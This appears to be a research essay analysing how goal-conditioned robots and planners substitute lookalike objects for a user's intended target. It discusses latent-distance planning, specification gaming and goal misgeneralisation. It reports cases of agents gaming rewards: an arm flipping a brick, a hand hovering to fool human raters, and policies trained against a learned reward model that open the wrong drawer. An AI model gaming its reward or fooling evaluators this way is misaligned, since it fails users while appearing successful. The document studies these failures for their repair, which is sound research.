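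success = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹) / ((n + 1)p).

| Lookalikes | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| 6 | 56% | 28% | 14% |
| 20 | 24% | 10% | 5% |

Barsellotti and colleagues placed at most six lookalikes in each training search. With six, an agent that correctly rejects four out of five lookalikes still fails in almost half of its searches.

The agent rarely encounters the objects in random order, since it tends to explore nearby rooms first. If the user left her backpack at the far end of the building, the agent may have to pass all six lookalikes to reach it. It then succeeds with probability (1 − p)⁶, which is 26% for p = 0.2 and under 2% for p = 0.5.

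An agent that tests every camera image also has many chances to misidentify the same object. If each image of a wrong backpack had a 1% chance of passing and the errors were independent, 50 images would give a 39% chance of at least one false match. Consecutive images are similar, so the true figure would be lower, but p for an object will generally be higher than the error rate for a single image.

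A stricter threshold lowers p, but it also lowers the probability q that the agent recognises the target when it gets there. The success rate is q times the formula above. Suppose a loose threshold gives p = 0.5 and q = 1, a medium one p = 0.2 and q = 0.8, and a strict one p = 0.05 and q = 0.4. With six lookalikes, the success rates are 28%, 45% and 34%, so the medium threshold is the best of the three.

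More searching would help an agent whose encoder ranks objects well. Suppose all six lookalikes pass the test but the target always gets the best score. An agent that stops at the first match succeeds 14% of the time, while one that inspects all seven objects and returns to the best one always succeeds. This search takes longer, and the agent has to know, or guess, when it has seen every object.

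### The best of many scores

Comparing all the candidates works less well if changes in light and viewing angle make their scores noisy, because with many lookalikes, at least one is likely to score high by chance.

Suppose that lookalikes score two standard deviations worse than the target on average, and that every score, including the target's, carries independent noise that follows a normal distribution. If the target scores t standard deviations above its own average, a given lookalike scores below it with probability Φ(t + 2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. All n lookalikes do so with probability Φ(t + 2)ⁿ. Averaging over the possible values of t gives the probability that at least one lookalike beats the target:

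1 − ∫ φ(t) Φ(t + 2)ⁿ dt,

where φ is the normal density. This comes to 8% for one lookalike, 34% for ten and 68% for a hundred. The best of a hundred scores lies, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean of all of them, which more than makes up for a handicap of two.

The agent can use extra effort to look at the same candidates again instead of adding new ones. If it looks at each object four times and averages the scores, independent noise shrinks by half, and the gap between target and lookalikes grows to four standard deviations. The chance that one of a hundred lookalikes wins then falls from 68% to about 9%. Keeping the best of the four scores instead of the average would again favor objects that scored high by luck.

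Averaging doesn't remove errors that persist from one look to the next. If the target stands under a yellow lamp, four pictures taken under that lamp may all be misleading in the same way. *PhyLatent* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated arm had to move a cube. The planner used LeWorldModel, a small world model that learns its encoder and predictor together. The arm failed when the researchers altered the appearance of the images, but succeeded from the same starting position when they restored the original appearance for the first planning decision only.

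### Searching harder for a plan

Noise also enters through the world model, because a planner scores predicted outcomes. An action sequence can score well because it leads to the goal or because the world model wrongly predicts that it will. A planner that keeps the best-scoring sequences keeps both kinds.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested the effect of searching longer for a plan. They used the cross-entropy method with 300 candidates per round, so 30 rounds scored 9,000 plans for one decision, and they ran the current plan in the simulator after every round. For one task, moving through a door in a wall, they planned with DINO-WM, a world model built on DINOv2 embeddings. The plans succeeded on 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, but the cost of the actual outcome began to rise after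 round 11.

This was an unusually bad case, partly because some position labels in the training data did not match the pictures. Across 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plan failed on between 0% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan in the search had solved. In seven combinations, it failed on 14% or more. In two others, where DINO-WM planned for different tasks, the final plan still solved every problem that an earlier plan had solved, 46 in one and 50 in the other.

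*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) shows how such a plan can differ from a sensible one. In one example, the cross-entropy method found actions with a latent cost of 4.40, below the 4.75 of an expert's actions, but its largest movement was 2.3 times as large as the expert's. To address this, Pham and Bera added a network that estimates the final physical state from the predicted embedding, and the planner also compares that estimate with the desired state. Average success over four tasks rose from 77.5% to 94.8%, although they also changed the search method and its starting point. A second comparison like this could tell two mugs apart if the state included each mug's position and someone supplied the target's position.

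### A distance that loses track of the goal

Better search and prediction help little if reducing the latent distance leads the agent away from the goal. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) examined this problem in TwoRoom, a simulation in which a dot must travel between two rooms joined by a door. Singh used a reproduction of LeWorldModel to encode pictures of the dot in many positions, then compared latent distance with true distance.

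| True distance (arena units) | Average latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

The latent distance hardly changes beyond about 80 units from the goal and falls slightly beyond about 120, so a planner minimizing it can end up moving away from the goal. Of 37 failed attempts at distant goals, 26 ended farther from the goal than they began. Linear regression could still recover the dot's position from the embeddings almost perfectly. When Singh replaced the latent distance with a small network that estimated the number of steps between two pictures, success on distant goals rose from 13 to 49 out of 50. He tested one environment, with one training run for each version of the model.

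Latent distances this flat would lead the planner to favour a nearby lookalike, because moving a few steps to the lookalike reduces the distance, while moving towards a target on the far side of the building does not.

*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao et al., 2026) shows that LeWorldModel's distance also has low points far from the goal, where nothing resembles the target. In every failed episode of an initial TwoRoom test, the dot got stuck in a region of the map. Quadrupling the number of candidate plans raised success by at most 3.2 percentage points on any of four tasks.

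Replacing the learned predictor with the simulator, which makes no errors, raised success by 7 to 12 points on the cube task but lowered it by 5 to 8 points on TwoRoom, where the planner followed a misleading distance more closely. Errors in the learned predictor had probably moved the dot out of some of the places where exact prediction left it stuck. By the same reasoning, a more accurate world model would make a robot more reliable at reaching whichever object its distance measure ranks closest to the goal, even if that object is a lookalike.

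Their own remedy is to link each training picture to others with similar embeddings, then measure the distance from a predicted outcome to the goal as the length of the shortest chain of links between them. In TwoRoom, this raised success on the most distant goals from 27% to 95%. The method depends on having no links between places that merely look alike. One version of the graph had two links that passed through the wall, and success was 16% on problems whose shortest chain used them and 96% on the rest. In a building with two similar bedrooms, a picture of one could easily become linked to a picture of the other, and the wrong bed would then be measured as close to the right one.

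In *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, Hu (2026) trains the encoder so that the distance between embeddings reflects how often one state leads to another. Three other training methods mixed the embeddings of upright and tipped cups together because the pictures looked similar. Hu's method separated them because a tipped cup never stood up again in the training data. The method could also separate a key that turns in the lock from one that does not, provided the pictures showed the cuts, but it could not separate two identical mugs.

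### Predicted and realised cost

A plan can fail because of the world model or the distance measure, and the two need different repairs. Zeng and colleagues separate these causes by calculating two costs. The predicted cost is the distance from the goal to the outcome the world model forecasts, and the realised cost is the distance from the goal to an image of the actual outcome. The table gives two of their examples from the cube task, each comparing a failed plan with one the planner considered that would have worked.

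| Example | Cost compared | Failed plan | Successful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | Predicted | 2.87 | 55.00 |
| Wrong prediction | Realised | 227.16 | 81.32 |
| Wrong distance | Realised | 207.37 | 345.24 |

In the wrong-prediction example, the encoder ranked the real outcomes correctly, but the world model had predicted an almost perfect result for the plan that failed. In the wrong-distance example, the failed plan left the cube 10 centimetres from its goal and the successful one left it 1.5 centimetres away. The encoder still placed the failed plan's outcome closer to the goal, and perfect prediction would not have corrected that ranking.

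These are selected cases, but the researchers also measured how often the encoder misranked physical states. They compared each of many pictures with two others, one showing a physically similar state and one showing a very different state. On the cube task, LeWorldModel placed the different state at least as close as the similar one in 45.5% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers' own training method reduced the rate to 32.8%.

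Lookalike substitution resembles the wrong-distance example. The world model correctly predicts that the gripper will hold a mug like the one in the goal image, and the camera image taken afterwards matches that prediction. The predicted and realised costs are both low, even though the user has the wrong mug. A low predicted cost followed by a high realised cost indicates a different fault, which the robot can detect on its own by encoding a new image after acting. It can't detect substitution this way unless the surroundings in the goal image raise the cost of the wrong mug, as in the tray example.

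The distinction also helps predict which repairs will work. Tian and colleagues added a small network that estimates the planned movements from the predicted embeddings, and penalised plans whose movements did not match the estimate. This raised success on the wall task from 39% to 76%. A plan to fetch a lookalike would normally pass this check because its prediction is accurate. A distance measure that accounts for walls would not reject the plan either if the two mugs were side by side on a shelf.

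None of these papers gives a planner a goal image together with a target and a lookalike that it could pick up or approach. The closest is a distraction test in *World Models with Configurable Perception*. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) pasted up to eight moving copies of the target, in other colours, into the camera images. With eight copies, existing planners kept on average 42% of the success they had without any, while a planner whose encoder also received a written description of the task kept 84%. But the copies existed only in the images and the planner's actions had no effect on them, so it could lose track of the target but could not deliver a copy instead.

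In *Grounded World Model* (2026), a planner had to choose between similar objects, though its goals were written instructions rather than images. It had to open the drawer of one of three cabinets that differed in size and colour, and it chose correctly in five of six tasks. Its one error shows that a small difference in score can decide which object a robot acts on. The instruction named the smallest cabinet, but opening the middle one scored 0.022 higher in cosine similarity.

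### Search at run time and rewards in training

The planners above search for a plan while the robot is working, and their networks stay fixed. A designer could instead train the agent with similarity to the goal image as the reward, which changes its network until its behaviour earns high scores. Optimisation then shapes the agent's learned behaviour over many tasks instead of its plan for one task.

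Such training often includes a charge for travel that nobody set as one. Designers commonly discount later rewards, so that a reward s received after L steps counts as γᴸs, with γ slightly below 1. Going to the lookalike pays better when

s_x / s_t > γ^(L_t − L_x),

where s_x and s_t are the rewards for the lookalike and the target, and L now counts steps instead of metres. If γ is 0.99 and the lookalike saves 40 steps, the right side is 0.67. The agent then earns more from a lookalike that brings only 70% of the target's reward.

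Random noise in the scores matters less in training than in a single search, because lucky scores tend to average out over many episodes. Consistent errors remain, so if the encoder always gives red backpacks a high score, training will strengthen the habit of stopping at them. Tian and colleagues point to a related problem, in which a policy trained against a learned reward model can learn to score well without doing what the designer wanted. Their experiments concern planning, so they don't estimate how strong the effect would be with a similarity reward.

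More training can also help if the reward depends on reaching the true target and the training scenes contain lookalikes that the agent can tell apart. ZSON had such a reward and still stopped near the wrong belongings more often than the right ones, so the reward alone may not be enough. Training scenes with only one object of each kind give the agent no practice in choosing between a target and a lookalike.

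The two kinds of optimisation also differ in how easily an engineer can correct them. A planner that compares mugs at run time can use a better encoder on its next errand, once the engineer has fitted the world model to the new encoder. An agent that learned in training to take the nearest mug may keep doing so after the engineer corrects the reward, until further training changes its behaviour.

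## Whether lookalike substitution is specification gaming

A robot that brings a colleague's mug instead of the user's has met its own measure of success but failed the user. AI safety researchers call this kind of failure specification gaming. Whether the label fits affects how to fix the problem. The designer has to change the objective if it is wrong, but rewriting it won't help if it is right and the robot misjudged what it saw.

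### A flipped brick and a hovering hand

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Two of the roughly 60 examples they had collected are useful to compare with the mug.

In the first, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside when the arm was not touching the block. The arm learned to flip the red block over instead of picking it up and placing it on the blue one, which is fairly difficult. Flipping the block left its underside facing up, about one block's height off the table.

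In the second case, an agent had to grasp an object and was trained with feedback from people who judged its attempts on camera. It learned to hover its hand between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it had grasped it.

The hand appeared to hold something but held nothing, as a second camera at the side would have shown. The brick's underside, however, really was high. A robot with the colleague's mug is more like the arm with the brick, because it has fetched a real mug that does resemble the photograph. To do what the hand did, the robot would have to hold a printed picture of the mug in front of its own camera.

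Substitution can be harder to notice than either of these failures, because no viewpoint will show that a robot has brought an identical duplicate. Anyone looking at the table can see that the red block is not on the blue one, and the hovering hand is visible from a second viewpoint.

### The case for the label

Substitution meets both parts of the definition, because the robot passes its own test with an object that is not the target.

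Even a perfect planner would take the nearer of two identical mugs if the goal image showed nothing else, so the failure doesn't require an incompetent agent. Krakovna and colleagues warn that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good learning algorithm may find an unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that if a planner's reward model is systematically biased, a better model of how the world changes can make the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently.

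The fixes are similar too. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the designers of the stacking task should also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the blue block's top face. Anyone asked to stack two blocks would take these conditions for granted. A rule that scores mugs by how closely they resemble a photograph also leaves out a condition the owner takes for granted, that the mug must be hers.

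### Four objections

A planner that minimises latent distance represents the user's mug only through the embedding of the photograph, so an error in the encoder is also an error in the objective. This weakens the objection that the robot may have just misperceived the mug. A traveller who mistakenly takes the wrong suitcase from an airport carousel has not gamed anything, because she is trying to take her own and will put the wrong one back if she reads another name on the label. The planner has no aim separate from its way of recognising the mug. Krakovna and colleagues likewise count a learned reward model that generalises poorly as a source of misspecification. If the mugs are identical, the robot may even have perceived everything its camera could show. The objection is much stronger for agents whose objective refers to the true target.

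*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes specification gaming to an incorrect specification and a different failure, goal misgeneralisation, to one that leaves something open. The user's photograph leaves open which mug the user wants, so one could say that the robot chose a permissible reading. But the distance computed from the photograph gives every mug a definite score, and it gives the colleague's mug a passing one. That score is incorrect for a user with an instance goal.

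The definition of specification gaming does not mention motives, so an agent can meet it without intending to exploit anything. The arm that flipped the brick did so because training reinforced movements that earned a reward. But the word "gaming" suggests that the agent exploited something, and cases of lookalike substitution differ in how far this is true. A planner that compares two mugs and takes the nearer one has found an easier way to satisfy its rule, much as the arm did. A search agent that happens to pass the wrong bed first and stops there also fits the definition, but it compared nothing, and optimisation pressure did little to cause the failure.

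The user might be happy with the substitute. This means the robot has not gamed its specification only if she had a category goal, not if she simply hasn't noticed the swap. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from the flipped brick to a winning move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and say they have no objective way to separate the good from the bad. Whether the robot has gamed its specification therefore depends on what the user wanted as well as what the robot did.

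### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal after training with a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

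When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had always been for reaching the coin, but running right had earned just as much in training. Putting the coin in a random place in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the same way collected the coin in 59% of levels, compared with 56% for a baseline agent, and the difference may reflect only greater skill at avoiding hazards.

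Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments is closer to lookalike substitution. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. During training, the goal had always been both yellow and a diagonal line, so the agent could not tell from the reward whether colour or shape mattered. Similarly, a robot trained only in homes where the one backpack was red might learn to fetch anything red.

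Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers want, the design objective is the score they use, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes the agent's behaviour. In their account, specification gaming is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and goal misgeneralisation is a gap between the design and revealed ones. To count as goal misgeneralisation, a failure must also come from an agent that could have achieved the intended goal in the new situation; otherwise, the agent failed for lack of capability.

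In one of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and learned to do so by following a guide that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the guide with one that used the wrong order. The agent still followed it, even though the scoring rule deducted points for wrong spheres and the agent could observe the loss.

*VLD* (2025) trains a navigation agent to reach the place shown in a goal image. The agent earns reward for reducing its true distance from that place and a bonus for arriving, so stopping in a similar-looking room elsewhere would not earn the bonus. If an agent trained with this kind of reward still stops at a lookalike, the reward is not at fault, and goal misgeneralisation is a better label than specification gaming.

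ZSON, the navigation agent that often ended up near lookalikes despite such a reward, is a less certain case. It rarely succeeded even without lookalikes, so it may not have been able to find and recognise the target.

### Asking the scoring rule

We can locate the fault by asking how the agent's scoring rule would respond if someone told it which object was the target. Let R(o; t) be the score of outcome o when the target is t. Suppose the agent has fetched lookalike x. Score that outcome o twice, once as if x were the target and once with the real target, and compare

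R(o; x) with R(o; t).

If the scoring rule gives the lookalike the same score as the intended target because it doesn't take identity into account, the specification is at fault. If it gives the lookalike a lower score, the fault lies in the agent's perception or generalisation.

The rule can identify the target only if the designer gives it an input that differs between the two objects. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several ways to indicate a target, including a close-up picture, an embedding of a written description, an index number and a 3D position. Two identical mugs may have the same picture and description, but they are in different positions, and a designer can give them different index numbers.

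The reward in *GoalLadder* (2025) is the negative distance between the embeddings of the current image and the goal image. It has no term for a number or a position, so two outcomes that look the same always earn the same reward. The reward in *VLD* does use the goal's true position, so it can distinguish between two places that look alike.

The test applies to the rule that shaped the agent's behaviour. For a planner, this is the function it minimises at run time, and for a trained agent it is usually the training reward. A researcher's scoring rule doesn't count if the agent never uses it. For example, the benchmark of personal belongings by Barsellotti and colleagues counts a stop at the wrong backpack as a failure, but the DINOv2 agent decides by similarity alone.

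Shah and colleagues ask a similar question about InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting. This would not be goal misgeneralisation if the people who compared its answers during training would have preferred the harmful answer. They might well have preferred it, because they had instructions to put helpfulness first. Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided.

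The table applies the test to objects in a building, mugs, keys and people. The building and person cases appear twice because different agents use different rules.

| Case | Rule that shaped the behaviour | Would the rule penalise the substitute? | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in a building | Similarity to the goal images (DINOv2 agent) | No | Specification |
| Object in a building | Reward for reaching the true target (ZSON) | Yes | Perception or generalisation |
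| Similar mug | Latent distance from a photograph | No | Specification, including the encoder |
| Identical mug | Latent distance from a photograph | No | Specification |
| Key | Latent distance from a picture of the key in the hand | No | Specification |
| Person | Distance from an appearance template | No | Specification |
| Person | Reward for staying with the true target (Lyu and colleagues) | Yes | Perception or generalisation |

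The two mug cases get the same verdict but may need different fixes. A better encoder might be enough to tell a similar mug from the user's, but an identical mug requires more information, such as a record of where the user's mug has been. In the key case, replacing the goal image with a picture of the open door would change the specification.

Any rule that compares only appearances will fail the test, even if its encoder rarely confuses two objects. The test identifies the fault behind a substitution, but it does not predict how often substitutions will happen. An agent can also have both faults. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes this point about misspecification and misgeneralisation generally. For example, a robot whose training reward was similarity to a picture of a mug might also learn to look only in the kitchen.

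### Robots that exploit image-based rewards

Many recent robots learn from a reward model, a network that scores a robot's attempts from camera footage. Some published errors of these models don't involve lookalikes. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model, gave the top score to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot trained only on a vision-language model's scores earned more and more reward for an assembly task that it never completed.

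Two papers on latent similarity come closer to lookalike substitution. *GORDON* (2026) rewards a robot for reducing its latent distance from the average final state of successful demonstrations, and warns that several states may be close to the goal by this measure even though the task is incomplete. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studied an agent drawn to states whose embeddings resembled the goal's. The agent headed for the nearest such region even when a shorter path led to the real goal, and it often made this detour even when it later reached the goal. This is good evidence that similarity can attract an agent to the wrong place, though the agent was not choosing between objects.

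In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) found that RoboReward, a rival reward model, often gave top scores to unrelated actions, such as picking up the wrong object, and that training on these scores reinforced the mistakes. On one real-robot task, training with RoboReward raised the success rate from 20% to 55%, while training with their own model, also called Robometer, raised it to 85%. They do not report how many of the failures involved the wrong object.

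#### Opening the wrong drawer

The clearest evidence comes from *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which found that Robometer has a similar weakness. The researchers trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success, based on the instruction and eight frames from each attempt. The researchers counted a wrong-object failure when the arm failed at the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out.

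Over five training runs, success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, and wrong-object failures rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward was instead the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer had opened, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. The starting policy and training method were the same, so the difference must come from the reward.

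The team then ran the trained policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each reward. The last row of the table shows a fix they tested later.

| Training reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True opening of the middle drawer | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with the other drawers put back | 18.3% | 10.8% |

An engineer who looked only at the success rate would conclude that training with Robometer had worked. Robometer's overall accuracy would not make the engineer suspicious either, because most failed attempts accomplish little and Robometer correctly gives them low scores.

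Opening the wrong drawer could become more common even though it scored slightly lower than opening the right one. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average score is above the average of the attempts it can replace. Before training, attempts that opened the wrong drawer averaged 0.61, successful attempts 0.64 and all attempts together 0.32. Both outcomes were about 0.3 above the overall average, so training favoured both.

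Stronger optimisation can reverse the improvement in success. In another version of the experiment, training could only choose which of 24 fixed random noise patterns the policy generated its movements from. In one run with 64 test attempts, successes fell from 12 to 4 while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. The same procedure with the true measure of completion produced 54 successes and one wrong-object failure. This supports the argument that a better optimiser would make the same mistake, possibly more often.

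Luo and colleagues also ran what amounts to the scoring-rule test, keeping the recorded frames and changing only the instruction. Attempts that had opened the upper drawer averaged 0.62 when the instruction named the middle drawer and 0.60 when it named the upper one. Attempts that had opened the middle drawer scored higher, at 0.75, when the instruction named the upper drawer. An instruction to pick up a cup reduced both scores to below 0.02. Robometer evidently distinguishes opening a drawer from picking up a cup. But although its input can identify the target drawer, its score hardly depends on which drawer is named, so the specification is at fault.

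The upper drawer counts as a lookalike because the measure of success separates it poorly from the target, though a person would not confuse the two. In a second task, with objects that look more alike, the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a cube of nearly the same red stood nearby. Robometer's bias towards one position outweighed the small difference in colour. When the wrong cube stood in that position, training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. When the researchers swapped the cubes, training eliminated wrong stacks.

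These experiments therefore show specification gaming by substitution, but they used written instructions and a learned reward model. They don't show how often a planner that measures latent distance to a goal photograph would do the same.

The repair in the last row of the table makes the score depend on which object the agent acted on. After each attempt, the researchers copied the state of the simulation, put every object the instruction didn't name back in its original place, rendered the frames again and had Robometer score those. An attempt that had opened only the upper drawer then appeared to have done nothing. In the stacking task, the repair raised success from 19% to 82% and left no wrong stacks. The repair should work even for identical mugs in a simulator, because the simulator tracks each object separately, as long as someone has specified which mug is the target.
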